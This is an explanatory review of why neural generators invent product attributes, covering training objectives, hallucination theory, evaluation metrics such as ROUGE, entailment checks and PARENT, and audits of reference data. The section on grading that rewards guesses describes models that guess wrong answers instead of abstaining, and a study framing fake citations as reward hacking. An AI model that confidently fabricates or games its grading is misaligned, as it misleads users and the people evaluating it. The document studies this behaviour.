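# Why neural text generators invent product attributes, and which conditioning methods reduce fabricated facts

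## What an invented attribute is and how neural text generators work

A neural text generator is a program that writes prose using an artificial neural network, a large set of numbers that training on example texts has adjusted. Online shops use such programs to write product descriptions. The shop supplies a source, which may be a few keywords, a table of attributes or a technical specification. An attribute is a named property with a value, such as "material: silk". The program turns the source into a short paragraph for shoppers, which must stick to what the source contains. Writing prose from structured input like this is called data-to-text generation. A well-known fault is that the paragraph may give the product a brand, material or feature that the source does not support. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

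*Stick to Facts* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the source has five keywords: high-waist, straight, jeans, blue, ZARA. In the bad description, the jeans are low-waist, black and from UNIQLO, and they "will not slip when worn for a long time". The description keeps only "straight" and "jeans" from the source.

### Two kinds of error, and the question of truth

The statements about the brand, waist and colour are contradictions because they conflict with the source. The promise about slipping is an unsupported statement because the keywords neither back it nor rule it out. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a contradiction an "intrinsic" hallucination and an unsupported statement an "extrinsic" one. In one of its examples, the source gives a hotel's name and a moderate price range. A text that puts the hotel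 in a high price range contradicts the source, and a text that places it in San Diego adds a location the source doesn't give.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a Google study of news summaries, instead sorted errors by where the wrong material came from. Intrinsic errors misuse terms from the source document, and extrinsic errors add terms that are not in it. The study classes "Nigel" as extrinsic in a summary that calls the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith". By that rule "UNIQLO" would also be extrinsic, although it conflicts with "ZARA". The definition of Ji and colleagues suits products better, since a shopper who expected UNIQLO and received ZARA has the same complaint wherever the word came from. Because the definitions differ, the shares of intrinsic and extrinsic errors in different studies are not directly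 comparable.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports what a text states, whereas factuality, as Maynez and colleagues use the term, is whether the text is true of the world. If the description gives the jeans a zip fly that no keyword mentions, the statement is unsupported, but it may well be correct because plenty of jeans have one. Such additions are more often true when they are easy to guess. In the news summaries, more than 90% of the extrinsic errors were false. That figure probably overstates the risk for clothing, because names and dates in the news are harder to guess than a zip.

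Maynez and colleagues would accept a true addition that improves the summary. Ji and colleagues report very little tolerance for additions in data-to-text work, which makes commercial sense. Chan and colleagues point out that a wrong brand name harms advertisers and that a wrong product category may break the law by misleading consumers.

Even careful authors mix up faithfulness and truth. Another example in *Stick to Facts* concerns a Prada backpack, with keywords such as "authentic", "leisure" and "laptop bag". One system described a flip-over bag whose flap deters thieves. Chan and colleagues' model, which uses labels for word types such as brand and colour, described a bag with a zip. They mark the flap as wrong and the zip as faithful. The reference, which a human copywriter wrote for the same product, does mention a zip, but the keywords mention neither feature. The source therefore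 supports neither statement, although the one about the zip happens to be true.

Chan and colleagues count the good description of the jeans as faithful. It gives the right colour, waist and cut, but leaves out the brand, ZARA, and adds that the straight design "hides the fat in the legs". Leaving out the brand is an omission rather than an invention. The remark about legs has no more support in the keywords than the remark about slipping, so they evidently exempt at least some advertising claims. Product descriptions consist largely of such claims, so an error count can change a great deal depending on which ones the annotators exempt.

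### How a network writes a description

The design behind the early neural product writers came from machine translation. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the source into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the words and their context. The decoder builds the text from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary, outputs one word, adds that word to its own input and repeats the procedure until it outputs an end marker. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used an output vocabulary of 80,000 words. If x stands for the source and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the words of the text, the probability of the whole text is a product with one factor per word:

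p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The simplest rule for picking a word is to take the most probable one. Beam search instead keeps several partial texts, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and discards all but the most probable results. Sutskever and colleagues found that keeping just two partial texts gave most of the benefit.

Their encoder compressed the whole source into a single representation of fixed size. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck and added a mechanism later called attention. Before each output word, the network scores every source word for its relevance to the decoder's current state. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network then uses the weighted average of the source vectors,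 called the context vector, to help predict the next word. In a description of the jeans, the weight should shift to "blue" when the network is about to write the colour. Translation quality fell steeply on long sentences without attention, but held up with it even for sentences of 50 words or more.

Attention gives the decoder information from the source but does not restrict which words it can choose. The decoder's last step is another softmax, this time over the vocabulary, which gives every word a probability above zero. The decoder can therefore choose "black" even when "blue" is correct. If it assigns, for example, 0.45 to "black" and 0.40 to "blue", the simplest rule, choosing the most probable word, produces "black jeans", and "black" becomes part of the input for every word that follows.

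Three generations of networks carry out this procedure differently. The systems of 2014 were recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and carry a running summary, the hidden state, from each word to the next. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network designed to hold information over longer stretches. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a hidden state of fixed size still has to compress or overwrite earlier content as new text comes in.

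The transformer, introduced by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) in *Attention Is All You Need*, does away with the running summary. It is built from attention alone, which connects any position in a text directly to any other, however far apart they are. The original transformer kept the encoder and decoder and still produced its output one symbol at a time.

Today's large language models are transformers too, but most have only a decoder. An encoder-decoder transformer has a dedicated channel, cross-attention, from the source to the text being written. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the now dominant decoder-only design combines the source, any instructions and the words written so far into a single sequence, which the same attention layers process. The vocabulary consists of tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, so a brand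 name can take several steps to write.

A user of such a model places the source in the prompt, which can also tell the model to be faithful to it. For example, a prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) includes the line "Use ONLY the information given in the triples", where a triple is a fact in the form subject, predicate, object. Such an instruction shifts the probabilities, often a good deal, but it doesn't remove any words from the vocabulary.

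All three generations learn mainly by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network's parameters to make the reference texts as probable as possible. For an encoder-decoder, training maximises the average of log p(reference | source) over all training pairs. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so each word of the reference contributes separately. If the reference has "blue" and the network gave it a probability of 0.4, the penalty is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.11. The formula has no term for whether the source supports a word. If the copywriter mentioned a zip fly that isn't in the source, training raises the probability of "zip" just as it raises that of "blue".

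A large language model has a broader training objective than a translation network. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a translation network learns the probability of a target text given a source text, whereas a language model learns the probability of each token given the tokens before it, with no separate source. Developers then train the language model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human ratings of its output. The model must learn to treat one part of the prompt as binding largely from this later training.

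### Counting the errors

The easiest way to score a generated text is to measure its word overlap with the reference. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the text's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, is a family of similar scores. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order.

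Word overlap can easily miss a wrong attribute, because the error is often a single word. For example, a made-up reference might read, "These blue high-waist straight jeans make the legs look longer and slimmer." A description that only changes "blue" to "black" still matches 11 of the 12 words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.92 out of 1. A faithful rewording, "A straight, high-waist cut in blue gives you a taller figure", shares only three words with the reference and scores 0.26.

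Real systems produce such cases. *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested a network that shortened news sentences into headlines. One sentence reported that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims was postponed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a scheme to return refugees to their homes. In the network's headline, the Muslims were postponed, not their repatriation, and the agency was pulling out of Bosnia. The headline still contained four of the five words in the reference headline and scored 0.57 on ROUGE-1, far above the network's average of 0.34.

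Across 500 news articles, Maynez and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 between ROUGE scores and human judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Overlap scores such as ROUGE give some indication of whether a text resembles what a copywriter would write, but they are close to useless for measuring invented attributes.

The obvious remedy is to have people check the text against its source. In the same study, three trained annotators read each article with a one-sentence summary, marked every passage in the summary that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. In a separate round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to decide whether the flawed summaries were nonetheless true. This work is slow and expensive, and annotators also make mistakes. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) paid crowdworkers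 who had passed a qualification test to mark errors in weather forecasts, football reports and phone descriptions. When the researchers rechecked 108 of the marks, they judged only 45% fully correct.

Automatic checking replaces the annotator with another model. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, turned each fact in the source into a plain sentence and used such a model to check the facts against the generated text in both directions. They counted a fact as omitted if it did not follow from the generated text, and counted the text as containing something invented if it did not follow from the facts.

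In one worked example, the source lists a riverside pub named Blue Spice, and the generated text invites readers to bring their kids. The model flagged the text but gave a probability of 0.72 to "contradiction", although nothing in the source rules out children. A check of this type may therefore detect an invention but misclassify it. On a set of restaurant descriptions, the method agreed with a handmade checking script more than 90% of the time. Some of its false alarms came from reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price below £20.

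In the news study, entailment scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.43, which is moderate but well above ROUGE. Maynez and colleagues warn that a system can pass an entailment check just by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always supports.

The newer option is an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to find errors in another model's text. It can mark the exact words and sort them into categories such as "contradictory" and "not checkable". Kasner and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 texts at $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini, against about $500 for crowdworkers. They rated about half of the LLM judges' marks as correct, roughly the crowdworkers' level. But the correct marks overlapped only 24% with the human ones, which suggests that either method alone misses many real errors. Judges can also have biases. In the tests of *XQDT* (2026),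 a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained for the job, was better than a prompted GPT-5.1 at detecting added, omitted and incorrect facts.

### Two early error rates

Chan and colleagues report that 48% of the outputs from a leading sequence-to-sequence system (an encoder-decoder of the kind described above) contained incorrect product attributes. They call the study preliminary and don't say how many texts they checked or how, so the figure is best treated as their own rough estimate that about half the outputs were wrong.

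The other early figure, "nearly 30%", has a clearer basis. Cao and colleagues rounded it from a hand check of 100 headlines, in which they found 27 false, 68 faithful and 5 too incomplete to judge. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 36%.

Product descriptions were not necessarily the harder task, because a longer text has more room for at least one error. The product texts in Chan and colleagues' data average 63 words, while the headlines had about eight. If the headline network had kept the same error rate per word over 63 words, more than nine texts in ten would have contained an error.

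*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to check phone descriptions for errors. It found at least one error in 57% of the descriptions by GPT-4.1 and in 34% of those by Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. The 57% is higher than the 2019 figure of 48%, but the products, sources and strictness of checking differ, so comparing the two figures does not show whether generators have become more or less faithful.

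## Theory: why a well-trained generator still adds details

Maximum-likelihood training pushes a generator towards whatever its references contain, and references often contain details that their source does not. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, blame this objective for many invented facts. It minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(y | x), where x is a source, y its reference and p̂ the model's probability. The cross-entropy has two parts:

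cross-entropy = KL(p_ref ‖ p̂) + entropy of p_ref

Here p_ref is the distribution of texts that human writers produce for a given source. The entropy measures how much those texts vary and does not depend on the model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from p_ref. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model therefore reproduces the references, including their unsupported details, in the same proportions as the human writers.

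Suppose that when a source doesn't specify how a pair of jeans fastens, 30% of the reference texts mention a zip, 10% mention a button and 60% don't mention a closure. A generator that imitates the references perfectly gives the three options these same probabilities. If it samples, choosing each option at random according to its probability, it invents a closure in 40% of its texts. If it always chooses the most likely option, it never invents one. But if 55% of the references mentioned a zip, always choosing the most likely option would add a zip to every description.

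Omitting the closure is harder than this suggests, because a decoder chooses the next word rather than choosing whether to mention the closure. The 60% of references that omit it might split equally into three groups, which next mention the colour, the waist or the cut. Each of those continuations has a probability of 20%, so "zip", at 30%, is the most likely next word even though most references never mention it. With sampling, the risk accumulates across features, and five independent features like the closure would leave at least one invention in 92% of texts.

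Training also penalises a model for adding fewer unsupported details than its references do. In the closure example, the imitator's average loss is 0.90. A model that gave "zip" and "button" 1% each would invent a closure in only 2% of sampled texts, but its average loss would be 1.85. If it gave both words zero probability, its loss would be infinite. Kang and Hashimoto found that 35% of 300 news headlines included a fact missing from the article text, such as the word "Thursday". A model that learns to predict "Thursday" in such headlines will also put dates in headlines where they are wrong.

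They recommend a different measure of fit, the total variation distance, which limits how much any single reference can add to the model's loss. This distance is also smallest when the model matches the references exactly, so a sufficiently flexible model would still learn to invent the zip. The change helps a model that cannot fit everything, because it can ignore unusual references without a large penalty.

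A generator can learn to add false details even when every reference text is accurate. The copywriter who wrote "zip" may have been looking at the jeans, but the network receives only the keywords. It therefore learns how often such texts mention a zip and applies that frequency even when the jeans it describes have buttons.

### Why contradictions need other causes

Imitation explains unsupported statements much better than it explains contradictions. If every reference for blue jeans describes them as blue, a perfect imitator never calls them black. Unless the references contain mistakes, a contradiction means the network has failed to match its training data or was given a source unlike those it trained on.

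One reason is a strong language-model prior, which is what the model would write from general word patterns and memorised facts if it ignored the source. Suppose the keywords are "little", "red" and "dress", but "little black dress" is 19 times as common as "little red dress" in the training texts. If the source influences the network only weakly, so that the keyword "red" raises the odds of "red" over "black" tenfold, "black" is still almost twice as likely.

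Similar word vectors are another cause of invented details. The decoder scores each vocabulary word by comparing its current state with a vector for that word. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "blue" and "black", tend to get similar vectors, so a state that gives one a high score gives the other a score nearly as high. If their scores are 5.0 and 4.8, the softmax splits the probability between them 55 to 45. Rare brand names are especially easy to confuse because the network has had few examples from which to learn the difference.

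The third cause, exposure bias, comes from a mismatch between training and use. During training, the network predicts each word from a prefix that a human wrote. In use, the prefix is its own output, including any mistakes. The network was not trained to recover from a wrong word, and may have learned to rely too much on the prefix. If it wrongly writes "black", for example, the rest of the description may well suit black jeans.

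Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this idea on transformers. They trained German-to-English systems on medical texts and tested them on computing texts, legal texts, the Koran and subtitles. They then trained some of the systems further with minimum risk training. In this method the model generates several translations of each sentence (four in this study), and training makes the ones with better BLEU scores against the reference more likely. The model learns from its own output, which avoids exposure bias.

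Two native German speakers judged the translations, counting one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the German. On the unfamiliar texts, minimum risk training cut the share of hallucinations from 35% to 29%, and from 33% to 26% in a second version of the experiment with a setting that discourages extreme probabilities. On medical texts, the standard systems hallucinated in only 1–2% of cases. In one example, the standard system turned the German for "We found him" into "Do not pass it", which could come from a medicine leaflet.

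Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability that the standard system gave to random medical sentences as translations of the unfamiliar texts. After the first few words, these sentences were about as probable per word as the correct translations. So if the system began with the wrong words, the probabilities did little to bring its output back in line with the source. In the second version, searching more thoroughly increased the standard system's hallucination rate from 27% when it kept one partial translation to 39% when it kept 50.

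The experiment supports exposure bias as a contributing cause, but about four fifths of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training. That method also added another round of training and replaced the word-by-word loss with a score for the whole sentence, so reduced exposure bias may not be the only reason for the improvement. The hallucinations in the experiment were whole sentences unrelated to their source. A product description that gets only the brand wrong is a much smaller error and may have a different cause.

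### Errors from perfect training data

A broader theory concerns facts that a model has to supply from its training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, analyses the base model, which is the network after pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a large corpus. The study shows that the model will produce errors even if the corpus contains none.

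Their method is to compare writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A test then presents texts of which half come from the training distribution, all valid, and half are random picks from E. The language model serves as the judge. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The result is a lower bound on the model's error rate as a writer:

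err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of wrong verdicts in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of possible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and the probability that those texts have in the training distribution.

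The factor 2 comes from the half-and-half test. An error above the cut-off adds 1/(2|E|) to the rate of wrong verdicts, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Below the cut-off, the wrong verdicts are on valid texts to which the model gives too little probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does. Valid texts there account for only a little of the model's total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

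Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, rescaling all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the cross-entropy, so training would make that correction.

With prompts, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge is wrong in 10% of cases and δ is 0.01, the generator's error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 18%.

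For spelling, err_iiv is low because a model can learn the patterns. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate, which is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, so the bound doesn't imply errors on them, and models rarely get them wrong.

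The full bound subtracts δ, a small term that depends on the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The last term is 0.12 for a million examples but only 0.005 for a billion, so the 20% rule is reliable only for very large training sets. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between errors, singletons and calibration.

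### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after the later training on instructions and human ratings because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

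Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for three. Kalai and colleagues tested this with a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would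 reject it. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models tested showed the same pattern.

This shows that grading can favour the worse behaviour, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and a bad incentive as causes but don't separate them empirically. Its own design compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs.

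### Objections to the bound

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable despite the bound, though some readers have concluded otherwise. Their example is a program that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, and the bound would not apply to it because it would be badly calibrated as a model of human text. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, also argues that errors are avoidable because models can abstain.

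Abstaining can also withhold many correct answers, though. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Calibration makes confidence match accuracy on average, but many right and wrong answers can still have the same confidence.

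Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala to ask whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. They found that, under their assumptions, a model that makes statements absent from its training data, a property they call innovation, hallucinates with high probability even without calibration. More training data alone cannot fix this. The database program avoids the problem because it never says anything new. They assume, among other things, that true statements are rare among possible ones and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

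*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) objects that assuming calibration forces a model to put probability on facts it has never seen. It instead explains hallucination in terms of information storage in a closed world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) grants that calibration and abstention help, but argues that neither can correct a model's inaccurate representation of the world. On its account, retrieval reduces errors because it changes the information available to the model. A product specification in the prompt does the same.

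### When the source states the fact

If a shopper asks what colour a particular pair of ZARA jeans is, a model without a source must recall the answer from training. If the keywords include "blue", the model only has to report that colour. The singleton bound covers only recall, because it assumes that the correct answers are random and that nothing in the prompt reveals them. Even if every product in a catalogue is a singleton, a fixed template that inserts the colour from the source will never get the colour wrong. Das and Srivastava's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also fails when the prompt includes a source. A description of a new product is nearly always a new text, but the source makes "blue" far more likely to be true than "black".

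The general bound allows for prompts, but it has little predictive power here. For a stranger's birthday, err_iiv is high for any model. For a stated colour, a simple rule separates valid from invalid texts, so err_iiv depends on how well the model applies that rule. The bound then relates the model's errors in judging texts to its errors in writing them, but it does not predict either.

Kalai and colleagues do cover some errors of this kind, which they attribute to poor models. Having a fact in the prompt helps little if the model cannot extract it. One of their examples is a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The pronoun is too far back for the model to use, so it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Another example is counting the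 Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably.

Details missing from the source look more like a recall problem, but the theorem also applies poorly to them. If a pair of jeans has a zip, the valid options are to say "zip" or not mention the closure, and the only error in the closure example is "button". The ratio of valid to wrong answers is 2, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative. The bound could be informative for a model number, which has thousands of wrong possibilities. This analysis assumes that "valid" means true. If it means supported by the source, references that mention a zip are errors, which violates the assumption of error-free training data. The imitation argument then gives the better prediction, 40% with sampling.

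The incentive argument applies only partly to product descriptions. A description can leave out the closure without admitting ignorance, and a shopper may not notice the omission. A model that has learned to guess in exams might still guess in advertising copy, but the theory does not establish that it will.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) study prompts that contain the decisive information. In one example, a car wash is 50 metres away and the question is whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday choices with a similar trap, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These questions require an inference and include a deliberate distraction, so the rates are weak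 evidence of how often a model would misreport a colour from a keyword list.

Hu and colleagues prove that a model chooses the familiar answer over the correct one when the familiar answer's pattern was sufficiently more common in pretraining. Their proof assumes that the prompt supplies the two candidates but does not otherwise affect the choice between them, which describes a model that ignores its source when choosing. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and that a model that has learned how two cues interact may use the prompt correctly.

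It is still unclear when a model writing product text will use its source. Theory shows that a model's prior can override a stated attribute, so that "blue" in the prompt becomes "black" in the description. But it doesn't predict how often this happens, or how the rate changes with a rarer brand, a longer specification or a stricter instruction.

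## Audits of training data: reference texts that say more than their source

A generator that imitates its references will add details about as often as they do. Researchers have estimated this rate by reading references alongside their sources. They call it source-reference divergence when a reference states something absent from its source. In biographies, news summaries and sentences about Wikipedia tables, most references diverge from their sources.

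### How often references add something

WikiBio contains more than half a million Wikipedia biographies. It pairs each article's infobox, the table of facts beside the text, with the article's opening, which serves as the reference. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) asked three crowdworkers per pair whether the reference mentioned only what a reader could infer from the table. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained something extra. One of them calls Michael Dahlquist a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table names no band.

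The pairs appear to come from the 1,100 tables that the researchers also used to compare generators. The workers differed over what one can reasonably infer, so their agreement was only fair (0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and the 62% is a rough figure. It also counts a reference with one extra date the same as one that is mostly unsupported. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) give the example of the cyclist Kian Emadi, whose reference takes his name and sport from the table but adds a date of birth and a nationality. A model trained on that sentence learns some correct links to the source along with the two additions.

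The evidence from the XSum audit is stronger. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by the journalists who wrote them. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark hallucinated words in the journalists' summaries of the same 500 articles they used to test models. They counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in it. Even so, 76.9% of the summaries met this criterion. Summaries with information that wasn't in the article made up 73.1% of the total, and 7.4% misused information from the article; some did both. The annotators' agreement on individual words was 0.71.

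Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' summaries were true and did not check them. They also give a harmless example of the second type, in which a summary says "President Obama" when the article mentions both Barack Obama and the presidency without connecting them.

The third audit was a by-product of building a cleaner dataset. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) paired Wikipedia tables with Wikipedia sentences. Annotators highlighted the cells that supported each sentence and deleted every phrase the table didn't support. In 30% of the pairs, the table supported no part of the sentence. Annotators deleted something from 85% of the remaining sentences, and the average length fell from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens. These figures imply that the table fully supported only about one in ten of the original sentences.

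### Where the additions come from

Training a neural generator takes many thousands of pairs, and paying people to write them is expensive. Dataset builders therefore often match existing texts with existing tables automatically. For ToTTo, a sentence and a table qualified if they met one of three conditions:

- They were on the same page and shared a number, other than a date, with at least three non-zero digits.
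- They were on the same page and the sentence matched at least three cells in one row of the table.
- The sentence linked to a list page, and the table on that page linked back to the sentence's page.

Each rule detects some content that a sentence shares with its source, but none checks whether the source supports the rest of the sentence. One original sentence reported that 77% of a place's 17,219 inhabitants were at least 20 years old. The annotators kept the population and deleted the age statistic.

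XSum has a different problem because it uses each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. Journalists have little reason to repeat a full name or date they gave in the opening, so the source may not include it.

Divergence also occurs when people write references for a dataset. For a set of restaurant descriptions, crowdworkers were given a list of attributes and told to put all of them into words. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that roughly 40% of the texts in a check of 50 pairs added or omitted something. That figure is not comparable with the 62% for WikiBio because it includes omissions, for which the workers were not penalized.

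Copywriters have stronger reasons to add details missing from the source, because they write to sell and may have photographs or the product itself in front of them. In Chan and colleagues' data, sellers chose the keywords and marketing professionals wrote the descriptions. A copywriter can hardly fill a 63-word description from an average of only 10 keywords without adding something.

A fuller attribute table would help, but shops often don't have one. *Towards Open-World Product Attribute Mining* (2023) describes product profiles as sparse, noisy and sometimes too coarse to use. The facts may also be elsewhere in the listing. In the data of *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026), 57.9% of the passages with evidence for an attribute were in the features section and only 11.7% were in the title, so a generator that receives only the title lacks most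 of this evidence.

### The missing audit of product data

Product descriptions do not appear to have been audited systematically, as WikiBio, XSum and ToTTo have. The nearest thing is a screening step used to build an advertising dataset. For *Attract me to Buy*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022) collected nearly 1.3 million products from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. A program kept only those whose advert contained more than five words from the product's attribute list. Testers then drew random samples of 100, and about 60% of the items passed.

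The main test was whether a person could write a similar advert from the product's attributes and video. About 40% of the adverts failed, even after a filter had removed the worst cases, which suggests that reference texts often diverge from their source in product data too. But this figure is not a rate of unsupported statements, because the source included a video and the testers also applied other rules. One advert for Adidas trousers mentions side pockets, which are not among the attributes shown but may be visible in the video.

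Yuan, Li and colleagues (2020) reported a counter-example in *On the Faithfulness for E-commerce Product Summarization*, where they observed that attribute words in their references tended to occur in the source. Qualified writers had produced these summaries, and the shopping platform had checked them strictly. The source was also much richer than a keyword list, with a product text of about 326 Chinese characters and a table of about 14 attributes for a summary of only 79 characters. However, Yuan and colleagues don't give a rate, and their definition guarantees much of the result because they identified "attribute words" as those that were almost never missing from the source.

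The problem also arises in advertising. According to the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), *DeepGen* (2022), which generates search adverts, removed training adverts whose content did not appear on the advertiser's web page.

### PARENT, a score for divergent references

Divergence also distorts scoring, because BLEU and ROUGE penalise a text for leaving out reference details that were missing from the generator's input. Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) to avoid this by comparing the text's n-grams, or sequences of n words, with both the reference and the table.

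Suppose the table has three values, "jeans", "blue" and "ZARA", and the reference is "blue jeans with zip". Counting only single words, the calculation for a generated text goes as follows:

1. **Support.** Each word gets a weight w, which is 1 if the word occurs in the table and 0 if not. Here "blue", "jeans" and "ZARA" have weight 1, and "with" and "zip" have weight 0.
2. **Precision.** Each word of the generated text scores 1 if it is in the reference, and otherwise it scores w. The precision P is the average. For "blue ZARA jeans", P is 1, whereas ordinary precision would be 2/3 because the reference does not mention ZARA.
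3. **Recall against the reference.** This is the share of the reference's words that the text repeats, with each word weighted by w. Omitting "with zip" costs nothing because both words have weight 0.
4. **Recall against the table.** For each value in the table, the metric computes the share of its words that appear in the text in the right order, and then averages these shares.
5. **Combination.** The overall recall is R = (recall against the reference)^(1−λ) × (recall against the table)^λ. By default, 1−λ is the share of the table that the reference itself covers, which is 2/3 here. The final score is 2PR/(P + R).

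| Generated text | ROUGE-1 | PARENT (single words) |
|---|---|---|
| blue ZARA jeans | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| blue jeans with buttons | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| blue ZARA jeans with zip | 0.89 | 1.00 |

ROUGE-1 scores the text with the invented buttons higher than the faithful one, whereas PARENT scores it lower. The full PARENT metric computes precision and recall against the reference for sequences of one to four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four results. For longer sequences, w is the share of the sequence's words that occur in the table.

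In the last row, the text mentions a zip that the source table doesn't support, but it isn't penalized because the reference mentions the zip too. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because a generator is very unlikely to produce the same extra detail as the reference. That is reasonable for a band called Silkworm, but not for a zip, which a generator can easily guess.

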